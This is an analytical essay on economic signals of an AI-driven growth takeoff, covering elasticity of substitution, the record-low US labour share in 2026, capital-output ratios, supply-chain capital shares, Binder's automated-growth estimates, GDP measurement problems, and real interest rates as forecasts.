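Almost all of these estimates describe machines that could do only particular tasks and needed people for the rest. The economist Brian Albrecht reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that Philip Trammell, who also works on the Stanford tracker, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect AI to change this. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right in future, once robots can do enough of what workers do to make substitution easy. Labour's share of income would then fall to zero.

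Albrecht replies that most estimates of σ are well below 1, and that in the past capital accumulation corrected itself, because returns fell fast enough to stop capital's share from exploding. But he accepts that AI could make substitution easier and finds it plausible that capital's share would then rise for a time. Trammell agrees that σ is not above 1 today, and his review with Korinek cites the meta-analysis on this point. They therefore disagree mainly about how far the change would go.

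Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and then stop. For it to reach 100 per cent without machines becoming perfect substitutes for labour, the return on capital must stay high enough to attract new investment however much capital there is. He adds that fast progress makes this harder by making existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price each year.

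This objection is weaker than it looks, because machines become obsolete when new ones get better or cheaper. Suppose the price of a machine falls by 20 per cent a year. Investors then need a return about 20 percentage points higher, but each year the same money also buys 25 per cent more machines. If the price keeps falling and the value of each machine's output stays above some fixed minimum, the return eventually exceeds any fixed required rate. Albrecht's doubt about that minimum is harder to answer, since customers may not want to pay much for the trillionth chip.

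Past estimates suggest that more capital of the kinds firms already had probably would not have caused a takeoff, however cheap it became. Oberfield and Raval's finding that σ did not rise while factories computerised also counts against the idea that automation steadily raises it. But these estimates cannot predict a sudden switch like the one in Trammell and Korinek's model, where robots are at first too expensive to use. Bontadini and colleagues also accept that their elasticities could rise above 1 if AI took over tasks that have so far needed human judgement.

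Estimates made during such a change would probably arrive too late. Bontadini and colleagues average over nine or ten years to smooth out temporary disturbances, and the most recent factory data in Oberfield and Raval's estimates were 14 years old when their paper appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves σ out of its tracker because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It instead tracks the capital share, which official statistics report regularly. But the capital share can rise whether σ is above or below 1, as the two economies with the same history show.

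## Signals in incomes and in the capital stock

Estimates of σ arrive years late, but a high σ would change other statistics that government agencies publish every quarter or every year. Owners of capital would receive a growing share of national income. The capital stock would change in size relative to output, and more of it would be computers and software. In some industries, nearly every dollar that customers spend would go to owners of capital, once all the suppliers are counted. All four figures have also moved for reasons unrelated to a takeoff.

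### Capital's share of income

In the CES function, capital's income relative to labour's depends on how much effective capital there is per worker:

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{AK/K_0}{L/L_0}\right)^{\rho}$$

With σ at 2, ρ is one half, so this ratio doubles whenever effective capital per worker quadruples. A capital share of 40 per cent becomes 57 per cent after one quadrupling, 73 per cent after two and 84 per cent after three. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects the share to go to 100 per cent in a transformation, but in this example effective capital per worker would have to grow about 22,000-fold for the share to reach even 99 per cent.

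The speed at which capital's share of income rises is therefore a more useful signal than the level it finally reaches. If capital grew by 30 per cent a year, it would quadruple in a little over five years, and its share would rise by about 3 percentage points a year. Nordhaus found rises of 0.2 to 0.5 points a year in the decades before 2013.

US workers now receive the smallest share of output on record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), whose series begins in 1947, puts their share in the nonfarm business sector at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a preliminary figure of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter, also a record low at the time. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0 per cent for the third quarter and calls it the lowest ever. The third-quarter figure can be a record low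 only if the bureau has revised the second-quarter figure upwards, so the difference between the two does not mean that the share has begun to recover.

The bureau's other figures help to explain the fall. Labour's share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In the year to the second quarter, unit labour costs in the business sector rose by 1.4 per cent and prices by 4.7 per cent, which implies that labour's share fell by nearly 2 percentage points. This is more than half the speed of the takeoff example, but business output grew by only 2.5 per cent, compared with over 13 per cent a year in that example. Hours of work rose slightly, prices rose faster than wages, and nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 17.8 per cent. A jump in capital's share is poor evidence that machines have replaced workers when output is growing at its usual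 pace.

### Other reasons for the long rise

Import duties can lower labour's recorded share of income without changing what workers or owners receive. The bureau divides workers' pay by the full value of output, including taxes on production and imports, which go to the government. In an economy with output worth 100, workers might receive 55, owners 37 and the government 8. If new duties add 1 to the value of output and that 1 goes to the government, labour's recorded share falls from 55 to about 54.5 per cent.

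Joel Prakken excludes these taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He considers a falling labour share the surest sign that AI agents are spreading, because the agents are close substitutes for some workers and are quickly getting cheaper. On his corrected measure, labour's share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. His series ends just before the sharp drop in the second quarter. Duties are unlikely to explain all of that drop, because corporate profits rose so much at the same time.

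Prakken suggests that early forms of software agent might explain the fall before 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the low elasticities economists have measured for most of that period, and there are several other possible explanations.

Market power can also raise capital's recorded share of income, because national accounts do not separate the return on a machine from the profit that a firm earns because it has few competitors. Suppose a firm pays its workers 65 and needs 35 to cover the cost of its capital. If competition forces it to sell its output for 100, capital's share is 35 per cent. If its rivals disappear and it can charge 120 for the same output, the recorded share rises to 46 per cent, with the same machines and workers. Investment helps to distinguish the two explanations. High returns on machines should lead firms to buy many more of them, but a firm that profits by limiting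 supply has little reason to expand. Both can occur together, as in Aum and Shin's study of Korea, where software replaced workers and allowed firms to charge more.

Housing raises the capital share of the whole economy because nearly all rent is income from capital. Statisticians include the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, so when housing becomes more expensive, income appears to shift from workers to owners. This effect cannot explain the record in the bureau's series, which excludes owner-occupied homes, government and non-profit organisations. The series covers only the business sector, which produces about 77 per cent of GDP.

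Self-employed people earn a single income from their work and their equipment, which statisticians have to divide between labour and capital. The bureau values an hour of a self-employed person's work at the hourly pay of employees in the same sector. If employees earn $50 an hour, and a self-employed consultant earns $200,000 from 2,000 hours of work, half of her income counts as labour income and half as capital income. If she then earns $300,000 for the same hours, the extra $100,000 all counts as capital income, even if her only equipment is a laptop.

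A change in accounting has also raised the capital share. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, has treated software as investment since 1999 and research and development (R&D) since 2013. It previously counted both as running costs. Suppose a company with output worth 100 pays 65 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use. Counting that software as investment raises output to 110 but leaves wages at 65, so labour's share falls from 65 to 59 per cent. The effect grows as companies spend more on software and research. Much of the extra capital income only pays for replacing old software, so capital's share after depreciation rises much less. The same would be true of AI hardware that becomes obsolete within a few years.

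Even real automation can raise capital's share of income without much growth. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it replaces workers but is barely cheaper than they were. A supermarket that installs self-service tills may cut its wage bill by a tenth and save almost nothing overall. Labour's share then falls, but hardly any extra output is available to invest.

### When land stopped being scarce

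Britain is one well-studied case of an economy that escaped the limit set by an input it could not increase. In 2025 Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson published a model of the British economy over several centuries, estimated from data on wages, population, land rents and capital. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, as expected if a fixed amount of land limited output. Productivity then improved for two centuries, and around 1800 growth increased sharply. Wages rose more in the next 60 years than in the previous 200.

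Land rents stayed almost flat after 1750, although rapid growth in population and capital should have made land scarcer and pushed rents up steeply. Production must therefore have come to depend less on land. The timing fits the spread of steam power, which used coal to provide energy that had previously required forests and fields. Even the stagnant wages of 1750 to 1800 are consistent with this account, because the population grew by about 45 per cent, which in medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter.

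If AI did to labour what coal did to land, capital and output would similarly grow rapidly while workers' total income lagged far behind. This has not happened. The comparison also has limits. Labour has a much wider range of uses than land, so it is harder to replace in all of them. And British growth, though fast by the standards of earlier centuries, never came close to 30 per cent a year.

### Whether capital should outgrow output

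Economists who agree about the capital share disagree about how the ratio of capital to output would change. Nordhaus's tests include a rising, and even accelerating, ratio. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left the ratio out of its tracker because it expects the ratio to fall eventually. Some kinds of capital might multiply before they raise output much, but once accumulation drives growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more.

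The CES function shows how both can be right. When σ is above 1 and capital becomes very plentiful, the ratio tends to

$$\frac{K}{Y} \rightarrow \frac{K_0}{Y_0}\cdot\frac{\pi^{-1/\rho}}{A}$$

With σ at 2, a capital share of 40 per cent and a starting capital-output ratio of 3, this limit is 18.75 if A stays at 1, and about 1.9 if A rises to 10. Accumulation raises the ratio, while better machines lower it.

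The result also depends on how statisticians count machines. They can value the stock at current prices, in which case a machine that costs the same as last year's counts the same even if it does ten times as much. Or they can use constant-quality units, in which case it counts as ten of the old ones. If A rises to 10 because every machine becomes ten times as productive at the same price, a single economy produces two very different series:

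| | Ratio at current prices | Ratio in constant-quality units |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 3 |
| Just after A rises to 10 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| In the long run | 1.9 | 18.75 |

Capital outgrows output, as Nordhaus expects, when it is measured by what it can do, but not when it is measured by what it costs. The two measures of computer capital have diverged for decades. If a firm spends the same amount on computers each year while the price of computing halves every two years, its stock stays constant at current prices but doubles every two years in constant-quality units.

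In practice A would rise gradually. If the workforce and its productivity are fixed, and θ (theta) is capital's current share of income, the current-price ratio grows at the rate

$$(1-\theta)\,g_K - \theta\,g_A$$

where g_K and g_A are the growth rates of capital and of its productivity. Let capital grow by 10 per cent a year and its productivity by 5 per cent. When capital's share is 40 per cent, the ratio rises by 4 per cent a year. It stops rising when capital's share reaches two thirds, and when the share is 80 per cent it falls by 2 per cent a year. An economist who waited for a falling ratio might therefore miss the first phase of a takeoff completely.

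Very fast growth does require a low ratio, whatever σ is, because a steady ratio equals s/(g + d), where s is the saving rate, g the growth rate and d the depreciation rate. With 25 per cent of output saved and 5 per cent of capital wearing out each year, growth of 30 per cent requires a current-price ratio of 0.71. Even if all output were saved, the ratio could be no higher than 2.9, slightly below the 3 at which the example starts. For the same reason, an economy with A at 1 and a saving rate of 25 per cent stops growing at a ratio of 5, far below 18.75.

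If the US ratio of capital to output rose now, after decades of little change, the cause could be the early phase of a takeoff or a wave of data-centre building that never pays for itself. If the ratio fell, the economy might only be recovering from a recession, as idle factories start producing again. Output growth would help distinguish these cases, but only after some years.

### Computers and software in the capital stock

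If AI drives growth, investment should shift towards the capital that AI runs on. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows this shift with three ratios, all calculated from the BEA's estimates of what it would cost at current prices to replace the existing stock, less depreciation. In its update of July 2026:

- information processing equipment, as a share of business equipment, had recovered to levels last reached in the early 2000s;
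- software, as a share of software and R&D combined, had recovered since the pandemic and was rising;
- software and R&D, as a share of all private capital other than homes, continued a long upward trend.

The equipment share was as high a quarter of a century ago, at the end of the dot-com boom, as it is now, and growth did not take off afterwards. A high share therefore does not by itself show that a takeoff is coming, because firms may be expecting too much from computers.

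These ratios also change when other parts of the capital stock change. If companies build fewer offices, the share of software and R&D rises even if spending on software stays the same. Including R&D is awkward because most of its cost is the pay of human researchers. A country that hired twice as many scientists would eventually have a larger stock of R&D, but it would also depend more on people.

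The ratios use current prices, so they can hide the growth in computing that they are meant to show. Software has a similar problem, because statisticians value the programs a firm writes for itself at what they cost to write, which is mostly programmers' pay. If AI systems write the same programs at a tenth of the cost, the official value of new software could fall just as its production is becoming automatic.

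### The cloud and the price of AI

Firms increasingly rent computing instead of buying it, which changes which industry's accounts record the capital. Suppose a bank has output worth $100 million, after subtracting what it buys from other firms, and pays $60 million in wages. It uses AI to replace clerks who earn a total of $15 million. If it owns the servers, wages fall to 45 per cent of its output and capital's share rises to 55 per cent. If it rents the AI service for $10 million a year, the rent counts as a purchase from another firm, so the bank's output falls to $90 million, half of which goes to capital. The rest of the return on the servers appears in the cloud company's accounts.

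The national total is still correct if the cloud company is American. But Bontadini and colleagues point out that the figures for banking, retail and health care will show too little AI, and that software producers will look more profitable than they would if users owned the capital. When a firm rents chips to build an AI capability that it will use for years, the accounts may record the bill as a running cost and leave the resulting asset out of the capital stock altogether.

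They propose watching two figures that bear more directly on AI. One is the share of income that goes to AI capital, by which they mean software, data and computing power taken together. The other is the yearly rental price of AI capital. If P is the purchase price of a unit, i the real return that investors require, d depreciation and f the rate at which the purchase price falls relative to other prices, the rental price is

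$$r = P\,(i + d + f)$$

(The April 2026 draft has a minus sign before the last term, but its derivation gives a plus.) A $30,000 chip with a required return of 5 per cent, depreciation of 20 per cent and a price that falls by 25 per cent a year has to earn $15,000 a year. When its price has fallen to $22,500, it has to earn $11,250 a year. The rental price therefore falls as fast as the purchase price, as long as the other terms stay the same. This is useful because customers of cloud services see only a rental price.

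The rental price of AI capital and its income relative to labour's are more informative together than separately. If the price falls and relative income rises, firms are replacing workers so readily that they spend more on AI even though it has become cheaper. If both fall, AI is following the path of earlier computers, whose share of income shrank as they improved. If both rise, the likely cause is a shortage of chips or a supplier with few competitors. These readings are tentative because a change in the bias of technology can produce any of the same patterns, just as it can confound estimates of σ.

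A useful price index also has to allow for quality. Suppose an AI service becomes 10 per cent cheaper over a year, the model behind it becomes 20 per cent more capable, and other prices rise by 3 per cent. A unit of capability is then 27 per cent cheaper relative to everything else. Official price indexes miss most of the improvement in capability, so Bontadini and colleagues construct a trial index. The decline it shows suggests to them that AI will spread widely in the coming years. It is hard to decide what "20 per cent more capable" means, since a higher test score need not make a customer's business more productive.

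In their framework, a falling rental price shows that productivity is growing faster in the industry that makes AI than in the industries that use it. Firms have to reorganise their work and retrain their staff before they can respond, so the falling price is a sign of what they could soon do, and AI's share of income will lag behind it. The national figure for that share could also mislead in the other direction, because a few companies account for most investment in the leading models. If those companies replace their own programmers with AI, the national figure may suggest easy substitution that has not occurred anywhere else.

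### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Growth can run on capital alone only if machines make machines without much human help at any stage. The capital share of a single industry is a poor guide to whether this is happening, because a chip factory, for example, might employ hardly anyone and still depend on suppliers who employ thousands.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore tracks the network-adjusted capital share, the part of a dollar spent on a good that reaches owners of capital once all its suppliers are counted. An economy with two goods is enough to show the method. Out of every dollar that customers spend on chips, 50 cents go to the chip industry's owners, 20 to its workers and 30 to electricity companies. Out of every dollar spent on electricity, 60 cents go to owners, 20 to workers and 20 to chip companies. If c and e are the network-adjusted capital shares of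 chips and electricity,

$$c = 0.5 + 0.3\,e, \qquad e = 0.6 + 0.2\,c$$

The solution is about 72 per cent for chips and 74 per cent for electricity. We can also reach the chip figure by following one dollar spent on chips. Owners in the chip industry receive 50 cents directly. Of the 30 cents spent on electricity, 18 go to the owners of power companies, bringing the owners' total to 68 cents. The power companies spend 6 of the 30 cents on chips, and half of that goes to chip owners, which raises the total to 71. Later rounds add little more than a cent.

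With hundreds of industries, the same calculation uses a table of who buys what from whom. If k lists the direct payments to capital per dollar of sales and M contains the purchases from other industries, the network-adjusted shares n are

$$n = (I - M)^{-1}k$$

where I is the identity matrix. The adjustment matters most when suppliers are very different from their customers. If the chip industry spent its 30 cents on legal advice instead of electricity, and law firms paid 80 per cent of their income to people and 20 per cent to capital, the share for chips would be 56 per cent instead of 72.

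In the July 2026 update, the network-adjusted share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below a peak it reached earlier this century. This weakens the case that the rise in the overall capital share is the start of a takeoff, because if machines were beginning to make machines, electronics should be one of the first industries to show it.

Market power also affects this measure. If chip companies doubled their prices and owners kept all the extra revenue, the network-adjusted share for chips would rise from 72 to 87 per cent without AI or other capital replacing any workers. Foreign suppliers complicate the measure too, because American tables record an imported component as a purchase from abroad, and tracing the labour in it requires foreign data or a guess.

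### The labour inside the machines

According to the lab, a network-adjusted share of 100 per cent means that production forms a complete self-replication loop. Whether this is true depends on how the calculation treats machines. Standard input–output tables count electricity and materials as purchases from suppliers, but a new machine as investment, so a payment to the owner of a chip factory is capital income even if he spends part of it on equipment that people built by hand.

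The difference can be large. Suppose that in the two-good economy, 20 cents of every dollar in both industries goes from the owners to machine builders to replace worn-out equipment, and 40 per cent of what machine builders receive ends up with workers. If we follow that money too, the share for chips falls from 72 to 61 per cent and the share for electricity from 74 to 64 per cent. In an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, firms would spend much more on additional machines than on replacements, so leaving out machine builders would hide even more labour. The lab's short definition leaves its treatment of machines unclear, and it has not yet published the working paper that will describe its method.

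For capital to reproduce itself without labour, its share of income has to approach 100 per cent in every industry involved, including construction, mining and machine tools. A share of 100 per cent in one industry would not be enough. For example, a company that lets out buildings may pay almost all of its income to capital, but this does not show that capital can replace labour in constructing more buildings.

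The labour share of the entire supply chain behind AI is arguably the figure most worth measuring, because AI can make growth independent of the workforce only if AI services become most of the economy and producing them takes very little labour. Many people follow the growth of AI revenue, but there are hardly any serious estimates of how much labour its supply chain uses. Such estimates don't require a forecast of AI's future abilities. Researchers could also study software development, chip design, chip making, chip factory equipment, data centre construction and power generation separately.

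The trend in that figure would be more revealing than its level. Suppose a country has 160 million workers, 2 million of them in the AI supply chain. If the labour needed per unit of output never changed, the supply chain could grow eightyfold before it employed everybody. At 30 per cent a year, that would take less than 17 years. Halving the labour needed per unit once would postpone the limit by less than three years. To avoid the limit permanently, the labour needed per unit would have to fall by about 23 per cent a year, enough to offset the growth in output.

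### How fast machines could copy themselves

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated that a fully automated economy using present-day production methods could double in roughly a year, though full automation alone would not guarantee fast growth. He discusses the estimate in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single industry. Let m be the materials used up in producing a dollar of output, and κ (kappa) the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If firms reinvest everything that is left, the growth rate is

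$$g = \frac{1-m}{\kappa} - d$$

If a dollar of yearly output takes 50 cents of materials and 75 cents of capital, and capital depreciates by 10 per cent a year, the highest possible growth rate is 57 per cent a year. Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries, using the BEA's tables for 2017. He looks for the mix of industries that can keep growing in fixed proportions at the highest possible rate, a kind of growth the mathematician John von Neumann described in the first half of the twentieth century. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery, metals and other heavy industries are much larger than in today's economy, and consumer services are much smaller.

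Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but no other technology improves. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it does the work of about four people. One server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and provides the thinking for more than a hundred workers. Mines need twice as much capital as now, because the best deposits run out and fossil fuels have to be replaced. Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings take six months.

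| | Plants run as in a national emergency | Plants run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | doubles in 1.2 years | doubles in 9 months |
| Some output consumed | doubles in 2.2 years | doubles in 1.2 years |

In the example with a saving rate of 25 per cent, by contrast, growth stopped at today's level of capital productivity, even when machines were perfect substitutes for workers. The difference is mainly due to the price of a robot. At $30 an hour, the work of a $30,000 robot is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder's economy therefore has a very high A from the outset, and its growth is limited by factories and power stations rather than robots. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, and plants ran no more hours than they do today, output would still double in just over two years, before allowing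 for mining, delays and consumption.

Similar calculations for other rich countries give comparable rates, so the basic result does not seem to depend on American data. But it is an upper limit for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and Binder thinks the United States would need several years to reach that mix. He also assumes that all buildings take equally long to construct, although a chip plant takes far longer than a warehouse. He thinks chip making accounts for too little of the total capital to slow growth much, and that firms could make up for long delays by building more plants at once. This is plausible on average, but less certain for an industry whose equipment comes from a handful of specialised suppliers.

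The strongest assumption by far is that machines can do everything, which input–output tables cannot test. The calculation shows that if machines could, shortages of steel and concrete would not keep growth in single figures. Forecasts of slow growth therefore have to rest on doubts about full automation or about how much people would choose to invest.

Binder's method also suggests that payback time could be tracked alongside the network-adjusted capital share. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* defines an industry's payback time as how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything the industry buys from others. If an essential industry has a payback time of two years, the economy cannot grow by more than about 50 per cent a year. Property letting would have a long payback time, because rents take many years to pay for a building, however little labour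 is involved.

Payback times could become shorter than the 2017 tables imply. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* considers factories without the space and services that only people need, average plants catching up with the best ones, and cheaper, shorter-lived buildings. It also considers production methods that use more labour and less capital, which become attractive once robots make labour cheap. Energy is the tightest constraint with current technology, so a fast-growing economy would have to devote much of its early investment to power.

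## Signals in growth, interest rates and energy use

A rising capital share can have many causes, but only a takeoff could keep an economy growing by 30 per cent year after year. GDP would therefore give the most direct evidence of one. That evidence might come late, though, and under some conditions GDP might not show a takeoff at all. Interest rates and corporate investment depend on what people expect, so they should move earlier, but it is harder to tell why they have moved.

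### Output, productivity and TFP

In a takeoff, labour productivity, or output per hour of work, would grow at least as fast as output, since machines would do the extra work and people might work fewer hours. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that measured inputs do not explain, need not rise at all. Its growth rate is

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - \theta\,g_K - (1-\theta)\,g_L$$

where θ is again capital's share of income. Suppose capital grows by 30 per cent a year while the workforce and technology stay the same. If capital's share is 40 per cent, output grows by 12 per cent, and accumulation explains all 12 points. If the share is 90 per cent, output grows by 27 per cent, and accumulation explains all 27. TFP growth is zero in both cases.

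However, a spell of fast TFP growth would probably come first. In the earlier example with a saving rate of 25 per cent, A had to rise 1.5-fold for lasting growth if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, which would raise TFP by 20 per cent. With σ at 2, A had to rise 3.75-fold, which would raise TFP by 89 per cent. At the recent American pace of about 1.2 per cent a year, the first gain would take 15 years and the second 53. TFP growth could then fall to zero during the takeoff, unless machines kept improving.

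None of these measures has departed from its historical pattern in the United States. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the year to the second quarter of 2026, business output grew by 2.5 per cent. Output per hour grew by slightly less, close to its average for 1948 to 2013. In its July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds output growth near its historical average and no break in labour productivity or TFP.

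Part of the current growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever pays to use it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent rise in real GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

### Investment that nobody records

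AI may also lower measured productivity before it raises it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI. Output falls to 90. Their work is valuable, but statisticians do not count new procedures and retrained staff as investment, so the firm's productivity appears to fall by 10 per cent. If the same 100 people later produce 120 units, productivity appears to rise by a third, although the real gain over the starting point is a fifth. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

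There is some evidence of this curve in American manufacturing. A 2025 study by Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that labour productivity first fell at firms that adopted AI and later grew, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* by the economist Nathan Goldschlag. If other industries follow the same path, many firms could still be near the bottom of the curve, or not yet on it. Goldschlag reports that only about 18 per cent of American businesses used AI in any part of their work in February 2026.

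Because of the J-curve, growth statistics might not show the preparations for a takeoff, but a takeoff in progress would be hard to miss. For true growth of 30 per cent a year to be recorded as 2.5 per cent, firms would have to put 21 per cent of their output into unrecorded investment in the first year and 38 per cent in the second.

### How new goods can hold GDP down

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that even with complete data, this average can fall when technology makes everyone better off.

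In his example, an economy produces only food, and its quantity grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the quantity of quartets grows by 1 per cent a year. People tire of having more of the same, so the price of each good falls as it becomes more plentiful, and food becomes plentiful faster. To put numbers on it, suppose that whenever the quantity of a good doubles, people will pay only a quarter as much for one more unit. Starting from the year when people spend equally on both, the economy looks like this:

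| Years later | Quartets' share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 18 | 67% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% |

Without quartets, GDP would have kept growing by 5 per cent a year. GDP is now lower than it would have been, even though people have just as much food and also have music. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall further, although people would have as much food as if quartets had never existed.

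Full automation could have the same effect. Suppose an economy with a single good grows by 2 per cent a year until machines take over all production and make a second good possible. People already have about as much of the old good as they want, so they spend all their extra income on the new one. For 16 years the machines get 30 per cent better each year at making both goods, and output rises about 67-fold. Then progress on the new good stops, while the quantity of the old one grows by 100 per cent a year. The old good accounts for only one 67th of spending, and its price falls as fast as its quantity rises, so its share stays constant. Measured growth drops to about 1.5 per cent a year, below the 2 per cent before automation.

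This resembles Baumol's cost disease, except that it does not need a task that only people can do. The takeoff would still be obvious in this example, because GDP grows by 30 per cent a year for 16 years before it slows. To hide a takeoff from the start, slow-growing new goods would have to keep arriving and drawing spending away from the old ones. Trammell thinks something like this has already happened with books. Anyone can get unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

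Trammell argues that tastes might shift towards slow-growing goods just as AI arrives, because automation would itself speed up the invention of new goods, and research spread over more goods may improve each of them more slowly. He also takes seriously the opposite argument, that robots that did everything a hundred times faster could fit a thousand years of inventions and improvements into ten. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. If machines do automate everything, the middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. The range is that wide mostly because so little is known, but it is a good reason not to treat slow GDP growth as proof that technology is advancing slowly.

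### A warning that comes too late

Some AI forecasters object to relying on GDP because they care most about the point after which people could no longer prevent a disaster, and AI might bring about that point before it raises output much. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a faction trying to seize power might find it worth the price. Raising world output also requires designing products, building factories and persuading cautious firms to change, which may take longer than winning a political or military contest.

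Their historical example is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated ocean trade, but world output did not accelerate strongly until the nineteenth century. Anyone relying on world output for a warning would have received it far too late.

Critics reply that a world average hides what was happening in the leading countries. The Maddison Project estimates that Britain's population grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous 500 years and remarkable for an economy that still depended on land. But Spain conquered far more territory than Britain in that period, and its population grew by only 0.13 per cent a year, hardly faster than before, so national growth would have been a mixed warning at best.

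A stronger reply is that AI might improve gradually. Weaker systems would then raise growth well before stronger ones became dangerous, and world output might double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. This would happen only if firms put each generation of AI to work before the next arrived. If they cannot keep up, financial markets are a better place to look, because investors can respond to a change as soon as they expect it.

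### Interest rates and expected growth

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Suppose someone will consume 100 units this year and expects to consume 110 next year. If η, the strength of her preference for smooth consumption, is 1, an extra unit next year is worth 1/1.10 as much to her as an extra unit now. If she is also impatient by 1 per cent a year, its value falls to 1/(1.10 × 1.01). She will therefore lend one unit only if she gets about 1.11 back, which is an interest rate of 11 per cent. Had she expected to consume only 102 units next year, 3 per cent would have been enough. In general,

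$$1 + r = (1+\delta)(1+g)^{\eta}, \qquad \text{or approximately} \qquad r = \delta + \eta\,g$$

This is the earlier saving rule solved for r, the real (after-inflation) interest rate, where δ is impatience and g is expected consumption growth. The result depends heavily on η. If η were 2, the same change in expected growth would raise the rate from 5 to 21 per cent.

A risk of extinction also discourages saving, because people may not live to spend what they save. A 5 per cent chance of extinction each year would add about 5 percentage points to the interest rate.

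Long-term bond yields should rise years before an expected takeoff. Suppose δ is 1 per cent, η is 1, and investors expect 2 per cent growth for five years and 30 per cent for the next five. Yearly interest rates would then be 3 per cent followed by 31 per cent, which implies a ten-year yield of about 16 per cent. If investors give this only a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expect 2 per cent growth throughout, the yield is 3.75 per cent instead of 3. At even odds, it is still only about 7.5 per cent. A normal-looking yield therefore rules out widespread confidence in an early takeoff, but investors could still think one possible but unlikely.

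Interest rates also rise through a second channel, the return on capital. If a machine earned 95 per cent of its price each year after wear, as in the economy where A is 1 and depreciation is 5 per cent, hardly anyone would lend to a government at 3 per cent. Governments and home buyers would have to compete for loans with firms that wanted to buy machines. In the long run both channels lead to the same rate, apart from a risk premium, because people adjust their saving until the return on machines matches the return they require for delaying consumption. But expectations can raise long-term rates before the machines exist, while the return on capital has a strong effect only when firms start borrowing to buy them.

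### What bond markets have shown

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates to forecast AI. They show that faster expected growth and a higher risk of death both raise real rates in standard economic models. They consider share prices a worse guide because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

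Chow and colleagues find that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates were followed by faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They measure real rates directly from the prices of bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but most of them estimated the real rate by subtracting a forecast based on past inflation from the nominal rate. Chow and colleagues also find a similar relationship in 89 countries, using professional forecasters' expectations of inflation, and when news about patents changes expected growth.

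The study has little data on the cases that matter most. The American series begins in 1999 and the study uses figures to 2022, so only four starting years have a full 20 years of growth after them, and those periods overlap almost completely. The data also cover only ordinary differences in growth, so they support the direction of the rule but cannot confirm that it would hold at 30 per cent growth.

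In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues concluded that low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly wrong. Rates have since become a little more suggestive of faster growth. The Stanford lab describes the American 10-year real rate as elevated but still within its historical range. Wachter and Wachter give a 30-year real rate of 2.7 per cent in May 2026, which would imply expected growth of about 1.7 per cent a year if δ is 1 per cent and η is 1. Heavy government borrowing can also raise real rates, so an elevated rate may not reflect AI.

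Looking at the days around AI news avoids some of this difficulty. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The revised version of July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. Yields should have risen if the new models made investors expect faster growth.

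Andrews and Farboodi also divide the releases by whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The falls are concentrated around the releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Dropping any three releases does not remove the pattern, nor does allowing for economic news.

Under the interest-rate rule with η at 2, their estimates imply that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes here include extinction and abundance so great that money no longer matters. Faster AI progress would be a strange reason for investors to expect slower growth or a lower chance of these extremes.

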